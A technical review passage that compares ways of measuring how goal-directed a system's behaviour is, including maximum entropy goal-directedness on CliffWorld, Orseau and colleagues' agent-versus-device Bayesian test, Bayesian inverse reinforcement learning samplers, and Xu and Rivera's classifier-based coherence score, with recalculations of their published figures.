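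Gleave and Toyer observe that maximum causal entropy IRL loses its feature-matching justification when the reward is non-linear, although it still appears to work well in practice. MEG is still justified in the non-linear case because its only constraint is on expected utility, whatever form the utility function takes. The search scores every candidate it tries by the same principle, though it may miss the best one.

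### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested both algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind pushes it one square further up than intended. The reward is +10 on the goal square, −10 on cliff squares and −1 elsewhere. When the goal had to be searched for, they considered functions that assign a utility to each state, represented by a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units. They ran all the experiments on a personal laptop.

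One experiment scored optimal policies for goal regions of one to four squares along the top row and the back column. The known-goal score uses the environment's reward. The scores for searched goals are averages over several runs with different random starting weights.

| Squares in goal region | Known goal | Searched goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
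| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The other experiment scored ε-greedy policies, which take the optimal action except that with probability ε they choose at random.

| ε | Known goal | Searched goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
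| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

For a single goal square, the searched score is lower than the known-goal score. The exact searched score can't be lower if the family contains the environment's reward, which it almost certainly does, since a hidden layer of 256 units can assign any utilities to forty squares. MacDermott and colleagues don't comment on this shortfall, but their caveat about lower bounds allows for it. Most likely, some runs stopped at a local maximum or before they had converged. Convergence is slow for an optimal policy because the best β is infinite. Since every run gives a lower bound, the best run is more informative than the average. A search that started from the environment's reward would have had a lower bound of 37.8 from the beginning.

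The searched score is higher for larger goal regions, and MacDermott and colleagues offer an explanation. Reaching a large goal region is weak evidence of pursuing it, but an agent following the optimal policy consistently goes to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares fits this behavior equally well and is harder to satisfy by accident. The paper's plots of where the agent spends its time support this explanation.

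The same effect appears in the corridor, where a walker that always goes left scores only 0.29 for avoiding cell 3. A search over final cells finds the narrower goal of ending in cell 1. Only two action sequences achieve this goal, compared with three that avoid cell 3, so the score rises to 0.69.

MacDermott and colleagues say that the known-goal score falls as the task gets easier, but it rises from 16.8 to 18.9 when the goal region grows from three squares to four. They don't explain the rise, but a larger goal region doesn't necessarily add more ways to act optimally.

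The gap at ε = 0.1 is harder to explain. The known-goal score drops from 37.8 for the optimal policy to 2.4, while the searched score is 26.1. MacDermott and colleagues explain only why both scores decline as ε rises: the policy becomes more uniform, so no utility function over states predicts it well. The searched score falls about as much as expected. If the agent has four moves to choose from, a perfectly predictable policy can score 1.39 nats per decision and an ε-greedy policy with ε = 0.1 can score 1.04, which is about three quarters as much, and three quarters of 34.3 is about 26.

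One possible explanation for the low known-goal score is that it depends only on expected utility, which a few disastrous mistakes can dominate. Suppose an agent makes one decision, choosing an action worth 1 with probability 0.9, one worth 0 with probability 0.05 and one worth −100 with probability 0.05. The most random policy with the same expected utility usually avoids the disaster but chooses the other two actions about equally often. The known-goal score is 0.25, while a search over all utilities for the three outcomes gives 0.70. But with CliffWorld's values of +10, −1 and −10, the known-goal score would be 0.67, so a single decision of this kind can't account for a tenfold gap.

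Mistakes may add up over an episode, because an agent that strays has to find its way back. The search for β may also have stopped too early. A simple check is to compare the expected utilities of the model and the observed policy, which are equal at the true peak. The published scores don't include these two numbers, so they aren't enough to tell whether the search stopped too early.

### The family determines the answer

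MacDermott and colleagues also define the score for a set of target variables, by letting the family contain every utility function over those variables. A finer description of the outcome can only raise the score. For the corridor walker:

| Target variable | Score | Best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the walker ends in cell 3 | 0.691 | End in cell 3 |
| The final cell | 0.699 | End in cell 3, with some credit for cell 2 |
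| The cell after each move | 0.736 | Be outside cell 1 after each move |

The last goal gives cells 2 and 3 equal value, and it reproduces the walker's policy exactly at β = log 9. Right-right then has weight 81, right-left and left-right have weight 9 each, and left-left has weight 1. A small change in the family of goals has therefore changed the goal attributed to the walker from seeking cell 3 to avoiding cell 1.

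*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that for any input-output system, some goal explains it well, so one needs a further principle to decide which explanations count. In MEG, the choice of target variables rules out some explanations, and a penalty on complicated utility functions could rule out more.

Leaving out a target variable can make the score too low. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the target variables for an instruction-following agent must include the instruction. Suppose a walker is told to end in cell 1 or cell 3, with equal probability, and always obeys by going left twice or right twice. If the utility function depends only on the final cell, the score is 0.35, because the walker seems to have no settled preference. If the utility may also depend on the instruction, the score is 1.04.

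They also prove that if the system's decisions affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the outcome. This limits how far ahead an observer has to look. The result holds because replacing the utility of the distant outcome with its average given the intermediate variables leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged. For example, if the final cell determines the walker's chance of a prize next week, the walker's score for any utility function over that prize is at most 0.699.

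### Restarts, recordings and certificates

Running Algorithm 2 from many starting points can raise the lower bound, but runs that agree haven't necessarily found the maximum. In the one-parameter family above, every starting value of θ of 3 or more gives a score of exactly 0.

An observer who knows the whole policy can compute an upper bound on the score. No model can predict a policy better than the policy's own probabilities do, so the score can't exceed the entropy of random action minus the policy's entropy. For the corridor walker this bound is 0.736, so no family can raise the 0.699 by more than 0.04 nats. The bound is little help for a deterministic policy, because it equals the general ceiling.

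In a small grid, a table with one utility per square can work better than a neural network. The table is a linear family that contains every utility function over squares. For CliffWorld it has forty weights, and the search has no local maxima below the global one. The search has reached the maximum when the predicted visits to every square match the observed visits, and any remaining gap shows that it is unfinished. The network would then be useful mainly as practice for environments too large for a table.

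When the policy is known only from recorded trajectories, searching for the goal makes overfitting worse. An agent that chooses its actions by coin toss has a true score of 0, but fitting utilities over the final cell to ten of its trajectories gives about 0.1 nats on average. Fitting the utility function on some trajectories and scoring it on others corrects this. The held-out score is an unbiased estimate of how well that utility function predicts the policy, so on average it can't exceed the true maximum for the family of utility functions.

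The fit needs some smoothing. There is a 39% chance that none of ten recordings of the 0.9 walker ends in cell 2. If that happens, the best fit gives that outcome a probability of zero, and a single held-out trajectory that ends there makes the score minus infinity. For small samples, Ziebart and colleagues suggest regularisation, which penalises extreme weights.

Chance events also complicate the fit. For large state spaces, *Structural Estimation of Markov Decision Processes in High-Dimensional State Space* (Zeng, Hong and Garcia, 2022) replaces the average log-probability of the recorded actions with the recorded reward minus the soft value of the starting state. With linear utilities, this substitute is concave for any set of recordings, which makes it convenient for the search. But lucky transitions raise its value, so the score to report is still the log-probability of held-out actions.

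Held-out trajectories come from the same environment and starting states as the rest, so they can't show that the fitted goal would predict behaviour elsewhere. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones that only fit the original conditions. Suppose the walker starts in cell 3 with one move left, and moving right keeps it there. The goal of staying outside cell 1, which fitted its earlier behaviour perfectly, now predicts that it will go right half the time, but it still does so nine times in ten. Arghal and colleagues note that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can design the environments and the agent is fully observable, maximises utility optimally and generalises perfectly. They consider these conditions unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

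## How does averaging over a list of goals work?

A search over utility functions reports only how well the best one fits. Orseau and colleagues start from a short list of goals and average the probabilities that all of them assign to the recorded actions. They call this average M_g, and compare it with M_d, the corresponding average for "devices", the reactive rules that serve as their baseline. If an agent and a device are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

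P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

### From counts to a probability

The agent side takes four steps:

1. Solve the planning problem once for each goal, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 elsewhere, and note which actions are optimal in each state.
2. Go through the trajectory's T steps and count how often the system took an optimal action (T⁺) and how often it didn't (T⁻).
3. Convert the counts into a probability, averaged over all possible error rates.
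4. Take the weighted sum of these probabilities over the goals. With four goals, each has a weight of 1/4.

The third step assumes an ε-greedy agent. With probability 1 − ε it takes an optimal action, choosing evenly among ties, and with probability ε it takes one of the other actions, again choosing evenly. Since the observer doesn't know ε, the method averages over all values from 0 to 1, which has an exact solution:

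∫ (1 − ε)^T⁺ ε^T⁻ dε = 1 / ((T + 1) × C(T, T⁺))

C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose which T⁺ of the T steps are optimal. The result is then divided by the number of tied optimal actions at each optimal step and by the number of non-optimal actions at each error.

This takes much less computation than fitting β in MEG, which requires solving a planning problem for every trial value. Changing ε doesn't change the optimal actions, so a single solve covers every error rate.

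The device side needs no planning at all. In the gridworld of Orseau and colleagues, a device's context consists of its last action (four possibilities) and the kind of cell ahead (wall, empty or one of four colours), which makes 24 contexts. In each context the device has some fixed but unknown probability of taking each action. Averaging over all such probabilities with equal weight gives, for a context that came up n times with four actions taken n₁ to n₄ times,

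3! × n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! / (n + 3)!

M_d is the product of these numbers over the contexts.

### Ten steps in a straight line

Suppose a walker takes ten steps to the right in a grid with four goals. For one goal, right is the only optimal action at every step. The walk has probability 1/11 under that goal, and multiplying by the goal's weight of 1/4 gives 1/44. Every step is an error for the other three goals, so together they add less than a ten-thousandth of that amount. If all ten steps occur in one context, the device average is 3! × 10!/13! = 1/286. The odds that the walker is an agent rather than a device are therefore 286/44, or 6.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.87.

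For simplicity, the example assumes that the walker had already moved right before the first step and that the cell ahead is always empty. In the actual gridworld, the last step onto a balloon would have a coloured cell ahead, which is a different context. The device average would then be 1/220 × 1/4 = 1/880, and the odds would be 20 to 1.

The example also has no ties between moves. Suppose instead that the goal is five squares to the right and five up in open space, and the walker goes right first. At each of its first five moves, right and up are equally good, which divides the agent average by 32, to 1/1,408. The turn in open space lowers the device average more, to 1/17,640, because no reactive rule of this kind explains why the walker turned there. The odds are then 12.5 to 1 in favor of the agent.

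A straight walk favours an agent because of the priors, even though "keep going" is a simple rule. The agent hypothesis leaves only an error rate to be estimated, while the device hypothesis leaves a probability distribution over four actions. Orseau and colleagues describe their devices as following a fixed rule with occasional errors, but their formula gives no extra weight to rules that are nearly fixed. Suppose instead that each action had a prior probability of 1/4 of being the device's preferred one, and that the device's error rate were averaged out as the agent's is. The device average would then also be 1/44 and the odds would be even, so the 6.5 to 1 odds come entirely from the choice of prior.

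### When the goal changes

People often abandon one target for another, and a single goal explains such a trajectory badly. Orseau and colleagues therefore use a switching prior, which averages over all possible sequences of goals. Under this prior, the agent redraws its goal from the list after step t with probability 1/(t + 1) and otherwise keeps it. A recursion computes the average without listing the sequences. At each step, it updates each goal's weight by how well that goal predicted the last action, multiplies the result by t/(t + 1), and adds a small share of the goal's original weight.

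Allowing for goal switches lowers the score of an agent that never switches by at most log(t + 1) after t steps, or 4.6 nats after 100 steps. For an agent that does switch, each switch at step t lowers the score by about log(t + 1) plus the logarithm of the number of goals. With four goals, a switch at step 20 lowers it by 4.4 nats.

The exact integral over ε can't be used with switching, because it requires the total number of errors for one goal over the whole trajectory, and each sequence of goals has its own total. The recursion requires a definite probability for the next action under each goal, which is available only when ε is fixed. So Orseau and colleagues run the recursion separately for 50 values of ε, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and average the results. They warn that this may become less accurate after a few hundred steps. As a recording gets longer, the range of error rates that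 fit it shrinks, until it can fall between two neighbouring values of the 50.

After planning, the method without switching takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of steps, and the switching version takes 50 times as long. For four goals and 100 steps, the method without switching takes 400 elementary operations and the switching version takes 20,000, both trivial for a computer.

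To see what switching does, suppose the walker goes ten steps right and then ten steps left, with one goal far to the right, another far to the left, and two that it never moves toward. Each of the first two goals explains only half of the steps. Measured by negative log-likelihood (minus the natural logarithm of the probability, so lower is better), the agent average without switching scores 25.4, barely better than the 27.7 for random guessing. The device scores 13.7 because the turn is the only unexpected step. With switching, the agent average scores about 10.1, which is better than the device.

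### The gridworld trajectories

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a gridworld with walls and four coloured balloons as the goals. They chose the system's paths themselves. The first two columns of numbers are negative log-likelihoods, and the odds are calculated from the difference between them.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 300 million to 1 for a device |
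| Direct route to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Detour to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 100 billion to 1 for a device |
| Changing goals, without switching | 64.49 | 92.14 | 1 trillion to 1 for a device |
| Changing goals, with switching | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

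The evidence for an agent is stronger on the detour than on the direct route, even though the detour took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough. A long path through a maze has many places to go wrong, and a system that mostly avoids mistakes is hard to describe by reactions to the cell ahead. On the direct route the margin is only 6.85 nats, which a device prior favouring nearly fixed rules might erase.

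The switching prior reverses the verdict for the fifth trajectory, improving the agent's score by 62 nats. It also shows when the observer could have noticed the change of goal. As the system leaves its first target, the remaining goals are equally plausible for a while, and the green balloon becomes the clear favourite only once the system has entered the middle corridor. (The paper is inconsistent about the first target, calling it magenta in one sentence and blue in others.)

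The classification of the wall-following system depends on which goals are on the list. Orseau and colleagues note that one might describe the system as wanting to avoid walls, but their list has no such goal. The result shows that a device explains the path better than four balloon-seeking agents do, and nobody would have expected those agents to explain it.

Random movement gets a 92% probability of being a device, but neither hypothesis fits it, since guessing uniformly at every step would score 138.6, better than both. If "random" were a third hypothesis with equal prior weight, it would receive about 95% of the probability. The posterior only shows which of the two explanations fits better, so an observer should report both scores alongside that of random guessing. The same check is useful for circling, where the agent hypothesis scores 37.48, worse than random guessing at 34.7.

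Two of the published posteriors don't match the published scores. For circling, the paper gives a negative log probability of 19.40 for the agent, but the scores differ by 19.47. The device score of 18.01 is probably a misprint. If the system circles a block of four squares, the device formula gives 18.08, and the difference becomes 19.40. For wall-following, the paper gives 17.24, but the scores imply 25.46. Neither discrepancy comes close to changing a verdict. The counts published for the random trajectory reproduce its device score of 141.64, although they add up to 99 actions rather than 100.

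### Trivial goals, false beliefs and patterned mistakes

A list broader than four hand-picked goals might include trivial ones, such as a constant utility function, which makes every action optimal. One might worry that such goals would predict any behaviour perfectly and so make everything look like an agent.

The likelihood largely prevents this because it divides the probability among tied actions. Under a constant utility function, each of four actions gets at most 1/4, the same as random guessing. The ten-step walk then has a probability of less than one in a million, compared with 1/11 under the goal that fits.

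Trivial goals do cause trouble when the behaviour really is random. Adding a constant utility function to the gridworld's list as a fifth goal would lower the agent's score on the random trajectory to about 140.2, and the verdict would become "agent" at about 4 to 1. This assumes that the probabilities of the four actions add up to 1. Under the printed formula they don't, because it sets aside ε for non-optimal actions even when there are none. This accidental penalty would keep the verdict at "device".

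The opposite danger comes from goals tailored to reward exactly the squares a system visited. Such goals can fit any trajectory, so they need very low weights if the list includes them. Orseau and colleagues propose weights based on description length but don't use these weights in their experiments.

A more serious objection is that real mistakes have patterns, whereas an ε-greedy agent errs at random. It makes mistakes equally often in every state and is as likely to make a disastrous move as a slightly inferior one. An average chess player facing a grandmaster is clearly trying to win, but loses by misjudging positions, not by playing well and occasionally moving a piece at random.

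False beliefs have the same effect. A walker that goes ten steps down a passage it wrongly believes to be open, and then ten steps back, has taken only ten optimal steps out of twenty, although it pursued one goal throughout. The general theory allows for agents that have an imperfect model of the world and learn as they go, but the gridworld experiments assume that the agent knows the map. To drop that assumption, the observer would have to plan with the agent's beliefs instead of the real map, and perhaps replan whenever those beliefs change.

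The error model also counts a system that avoids a goal as pursuing it. Because ε can be as high as 1, a long enough trajectory that never includes the optimal action fits an agent with ε near 1 better than it fits random guessing. Restricting ε to values below the error rate of random guessing would prevent this.

Device rules such as "turn right at a wall" describe how a mechanism works, not the laws of physics that Dennett's physical stance relies on. Dennett also had an intermediate stance, which predicts things from their design. Orseau and colleagues leave it out, though their devices seem to fit it better. The choice of rules affects the calculation, whichever stance they are filed under. For example, a device that remembered its last ten actions could explain many more trajectories, which would lower the agent's odds. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) points out that an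 algorithm that separates agents from non-agents needs a well-defined class of each beforehand.

### Longer lists

A list with one goal for each of CliffWorld's 40 squares requires solving 40 planning problems, which is easy. Allowing any set of squares as the goal region raises that number to about a trillion, and allowing real-valued utilities makes the list infinite.

A longer list also gives each goal less weight. If the ten-step walk had 40 candidate goals and still only one fitted, the agent average would be 1/440 and the odds would shift to about 1.5 to 1 in favor of a device. The length of the list is therefore part of the prior, and adding irrelevant goals makes agents harder to detect.

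Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning handles infinite lists by sampling. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) put a prior on the reward of every state and assume the agent is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that its action probabilities are proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the optimal action value. Mistakes that lose more value are therefore rarer, which partly answers the objection to ε-greedy errors. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the space of reward functions that visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step proposes a small change to the rewards and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the new posterior probability to the old.

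In principle, every proposal requires solving a planning problem. The PolicyWalk algorithm saves work by storing the optimal policy. While that policy stays optimal, the action values are linear in the rewards and easy to update. When a proposal makes some other action better, a few rounds of policy improvement from the old policy usually find the new optimal one.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that with a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows only with the square of the number of states, N, if the largest possible reward is of order 1/N. With β fixed, smaller rewards imply a more random agent, though Ramachandran and Amir consider the condition harmless because one can scale the rewards up again afterwards. With 1,000 states, a largest reward of 1/1,000 and γ = 0.9, optimal action values differ by at most 0.02, and at β = 1 the best action is at most 2% more likely than the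 worst. Even then, the bound in the proof contains a factor of e^40. The theorem is therefore little help in deciding how long to run the sampler on purposeful behaviour.

Measured running times are more informative. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, which proposes action values instead of rewards, and compares it with PolicyWalk. Computing action values from rewards requires solving a planning problem, but computing rewards from action values takes a single application of the Bellman equation, which gives the reward as the action's value minus the discounted value of what follows. The table gives the seconds needed per effective sample, which accounts for the similarity of successive samples.

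| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Drawing a thousand effective samples on the largest grid would take almost three days with PolicyWalk and 13 minutes with ValueWalk. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still uses PolicyWalk for an environment where rewards have a known structure with few parameters, and ValueWalk for environments where every state has its own reward, with 200 to 1,000 samples per run after 100 warm-up steps.

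Sampling can also infer the number of goals. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, group whole trajectories by shared goal, whereas the switching prior lets the goal change within a trajectory. Their sampler runs 100 rounds of soft value iteration for each likelihood it computes. On a 100-state grid, it sorted 20 trajectories perfectly into two groups after 500 sweeps, which took 134 seconds. After 300 sweeps it still had three groups, so stopping a chain early can give the wrong number. With three kinds of agent, it found the right number of groups but misplaced many trajectories because different goals had led to similar paths.

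For very large problems, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) replaces sampling with a bell-shaped approximation to the posterior over action values, fitted by gradient descent. On 100 random 8 by 8 gridworlds, the method's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time.

None of these methods directly yields a goal-directedness score. They estimate which goals are plausible if the system is an agent. This requires only ratios of probabilities, so the posterior's normalising constant, M_g, cancels. But the score requires comparing M_g with M_d. One could estimate M_g by drawing utility functions from the prior and averaging the probabilities they assign to the actions, solving one planning problem per draw. If only one utility function in a million explains the behaviour, this takes many millions of draws. Running a series of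 chains that move gradually from the prior to the posterior takes far fewer, but the sampling has to be repeated for each chain. The variational method doesn't supply M_g either. A standard variational objective would give a lower bound on log M_g, but this one averages the action probabilities before taking logarithms, so it isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

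## Can sampled policies and a classifier replace fitting a goal?

Averaging over infinitely many goals can require solving millions of planning problems for each policy scored. Xu and Rivera estimate a similar average with a classifier, so the planning happens in advance. The forum post *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (dx26, 2024) had proposed the same score under the name "coherence".

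Xu and Rivera use three ways of drawing a policy:

- Uniform policy sampling (UPS) picks an action for each state at random.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS) draws a reward between −1 and 1 for every state or transition, then takes an optimal policy for those rewards.
- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) works like URS but rewards only a random subset of the states or transitions, as a rough way of favouring simple goals.

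The basic score of a policy π is how many times likelier it is under URS than under UPS:

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)

Variants put USS in the numerator and either UPS or URS in the denominator. All the policies are deterministic, so the corridor walker that goes right with probability 0.9 has no score. For systems that act suboptimally, Xu and Rivera suggest also sampling policies whose expected reward is within a random margin of the best.

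### Two states by hand

Suppose a world has two states, A and B, and two actions, stay and move. Each state gets a random reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. The optimal policy stays in the state with the higher reward and moves from the other. This gives two possible policies, depending on which state has the higher reward. Each is optimal half the time, and UPS produces each with probability 1/4, so both score 2. The other two policies score 0 because "always stay" never leaves the worse state if it starts there, and "always move" keeps leaving the better one.

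The last column of the table shows what happens at γ = 0.9 if the four transitions get independent rewards instead of the states.

| Policy | In A | In B | Score, state rewards | Score, transition rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settle in A | stay | move | 2 | 1.36 |
| Settle in B | move | stay | 2 | 1.36 |
| Always move | move | move | 0 | 1.17 |
| Always stay | stay | stay | 0 | 0.12 |

"Always move" now scores above 1, because the moves between A and B may have high rewards. If γ were 0, only the next reward would count. Each action would then be equally likely to be the best choice in its state, independently of the other state, and all four policies would score 1.

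The average score over all policies is always 1, because the probabilities under URS add up to 1. A policy scores highly only if it is optimal for an unusually large share of reward functions, whereas a high MEG requires just one utility function that predicts the policy well. A system that perfectly pursues a single peculiar goal could therefore get a high MEG and a low score here.

### Why counting fails

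P(π | URS) can be estimated by drawing many reward functions, solving each one and counting how often π comes out, but the number of draws needed grows quickly with the number of states. With ten states and four actions there are 4¹⁰ policies, or about a million, so even a policy with a score of 100 would turn up only about once in 10,000 solves. Taxi, a small game that Xu and Rivera also use, has 500 states and six actions. That makes 6⁵⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁸⁹, so no feasible number of draws would produce a given policy even once.

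For small problems, the numerator of the score can also be estimated geometrically. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012) describes how the reward functions that make a given policy optimal form a convex polytope, a flat-sided region in the space of rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same fact. The numerator is the fraction of reward space that this region fills. In the two-state world with state rewards, the region is half of a square. With ten states and four actions, it is defined by 30 linear inequalities, one for each alternative action in each state. Randomised algorithms can estimate such volumes without enumerating the other policies. Xu and Rivera call direct estimation intractable. This is true of Taxi-sized problems but seems too pessimistic for ten states.

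### From a classifier to a ratio

Suppose one flips a fair coin and draws a policy by URS for heads and by UPS for tails. Let a be the policy's probability under URS and b its probability under UPS. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin landed heads is

p = 0.5a / (0.5a + 0.5b) = a / (a + b)

Dividing p by 1 − p gives a/b, which is the score. For "settle in A" with state rewards, a is 1/2 and b is 1/4, so p is 2/3 and the score is 2.

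A classifier can estimate p without a or b being known. Training uses equal numbers of sampled URS and UPS policies, labeled by source, and teaches the classifier to output the probability that a policy came from URS. With enough data and a flexible enough model, this output approaches p. Statisticians call this density-ratio estimation and have studied its failures closely.

*Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) shows that when two classes are easy to tell apart, a classifier can reach almost perfect accuracy with a poor estimate of the ratio. In the paper's experiments, this happened when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, exceeded about 20 nats. Here the divergence of URS from UPS is the average logarithm of the score over URS policies. It can't exceed 10 log 4, or 13.9 nats, in the ten-state problems,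 but in Taxi the limit is 500 log 6, or 896 nats.

Rhodes and colleagues found that the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) illustrates the cause with two sets of points that barely overlap. If a straight line separates the training points perfectly, the classifier can always lower its loss by becoming more confident, so its weights grow without limit even though the correct weights are moderate.

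Poor calibration causes errors even when the classes overlap. An output of 0.99 implies a score of 99, and an output of 0.999 implies 999. Both put the policy in the same class, so we cannot tell from accuracy which is right. A partial check is to average the estimated scores over random policies, which should give about 1.

The estimate can also fail for a policy unlike any in the training set. For example, a training set of optimal and random policies probably contains no wall-followers, so the classifier's output for one is an extrapolation, even though the wall-follower's exact score is well defined.

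Xu and Rivera anticipate the problem of easily separated classes and suggest a chain of baselines:

P(π | USS)/P(π | UPS) = P(π | USS)/P(π | URS) × P(π | URS)/P(π | UPS)

Each factor compares two classes that are closer together. Rhodes and colleagues developed a general form of this idea and used it to estimate divergences above 30 nats. However, *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) points out that each classifier in a chain is trained on one pair of classes but applied to inputs from outside that pair, which can make the product inaccurate. The paper proposes using a single classifier for all the classes instead. For policies, this would mean training one three-way classifier on UPS, URS and USS and computing each ratio from two of its outputs.

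Newer estimators have the same difficulty. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) says that its method may perform poorly when distributions don't overlap, and recommends plotting the estimated log-ratios for samples from each class. Extremely large positive or negative values are a warning sign.

### Ten thousand small MDPs

For their first experiment, Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 random MDPs with ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9. Transitions were deterministic, and every state had at least one self-loop, an action that left the agent where it was. They rewarded a random number of transitions in each MDP, solved half of the MDPs and assigned random policies to the rest. Then they trained logistic regressions and small neural networks to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

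The number of self-loops in the policy was the most predictive feature, followed by the number of states directly reachable from those the policy visits, and then by how long the policy takes to enter a repeating loop. Optimal policies had fewer self-loops and visited states from which more states were directly reachable. Combining features added only 0.01 to 0.04 to the accuracy, and the neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression.

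This pattern is expected, because a policy that maximises reward usually has one good place to settle and should head there from everywhere else. In the two-state world, "always stay" has the most self-loops and scores just 0.12 with transition rewards. Xu and Rivera connect the result to theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues about optimal policies that tend to keep their options open. Turner and colleagues treat this tendency as a form of power-seeking.

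A classifier that receives only summary features can at best estimate the average score of all policies with the same features, not the score of an individual policy. For example, it gives a random policy that happens to have few self-loops the same rating as an optimal policy with equally few.

Raw policies are also a poor input, because "action 3 in state 7" reveals nothing about the reward until one knows where action 3 leads, and a logistic regression on the raw numbers can't combine the two facts. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove that for a fixed non-constant reward over states and a randomly drawn environment, every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal. The proof swaps the transition probabilities of the actions on which two policies differ, which turns each environment where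 one policy is optimal into an equally likely one where the other is. The result holds for any distribution of environments in which the action labels are interchangeable.

Xu and Rivera also tried less structured MDPs, in which each action could lead to any state with random probabilities. They drew 10,000 reward functions and found that the optimal policies were spread almost uniformly. The most common policy occurred between one and three times, and making the rewards sparser did not change this. They found a similar but slightly weaker result for deterministic MDPs with random transitions.

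The theorem of Harwood and colleagues only partly explains this, because it averages over environments and the spread could still be uneven within each one. Another likely reason is that when every action can lead almost anywhere, actions differ little in their long-run consequences. The immediate rewards then determine each choice separately, much as they do in the two-state world when γ is 0. Nearly every policy in such an environment has a score close to 1, so there is little for a classifier to detect.

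However, the count of repeats is weak evidence of uniformity. Assume that these MDPs also had about a million policies. If URS were perfectly uniform, 10,000 draws would contain about 48 matching pairs, and the most common policy would usually occur twice. If instead 90% of policies were never optimal and the rest were equally likely, with a score of 10 each, there would still be about a 70% chance that no policy occurred more than three times. The number of matching pairs would easily distinguish the two cases, since it would be about 480 in the second.

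The classifiers also failed to tell USS policies from URS policies in the small MDPs, and Xu and Rivera conclude that the classifiers' features and architectures were insufficient. But USS rewards half of the transitions on average, so the two kinds of policy may be nearly the same, in which case the failure doesn't show a flaw in the classifiers.

### The Taxi experiment

In Taxi, the agent drives around a small grid, picks up a passenger and delivers them to a destination. Xu and Rivera consider it too complex for exact planning here, so they replaced optimal policies with trained ones. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards, with about 1% of states rewarded, and 50 on dense rewards, with 10,000 episodes for each policy. (The printed range for the near-zero rewards in the sparse case runs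 up to 10⁹, presumably a misprint for 10⁻⁹.)

They then trained 40 graph neural networks, which use the layout of states and actions, to tell sparse from dense. With enough training, the test loss fell below 0.2, compared with 0.69 for guessing. But the test set had at most 20 policies, and the ensemble used in later tests included any network with a loss below 0.6, which is not much better than guessing.

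Good classification on this scale cannot establish a large ratio. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves that a lower bound on the divergence between two distributions cannot exceed log N if it must hold with high confidence for all distributions. Here N is the number of samples from the distribution in the denominator. With 50 dense-reward policies, the limit is 3.9 nats, which corresponds to a typical ratio of about 50.

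The next step was to rate policies from outside the training set. The ratings below are for the ratio of URS to UPS.

| Policies | What Xu and Rivera expected | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on Taxi's normal reward | High | High |
| The same, improved by searching ahead | Higher | About as high, but less confident |
| The same, with about half of the self-loops removed | Lower | Higher |

The self-loop result was unexpected. With rewards on states, a near-optimal policy should often stay where the reward is high, so removing self-loops at random should harm it. The result for searching ahead depended on the classifier, as classifiers with higher losses tended to rate these policies below the originals.

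The Taxi policies in this comparison were trained for only ten episodes to avoid numerical problems. Ten episodes allow at most 2,000 moves, fewer than the 3,000 entries in the table of action values. The policies had therefore barely begun to learn, so a high rating for one of them is little evidence that the classifiers recognise competent pursuit of a goal.

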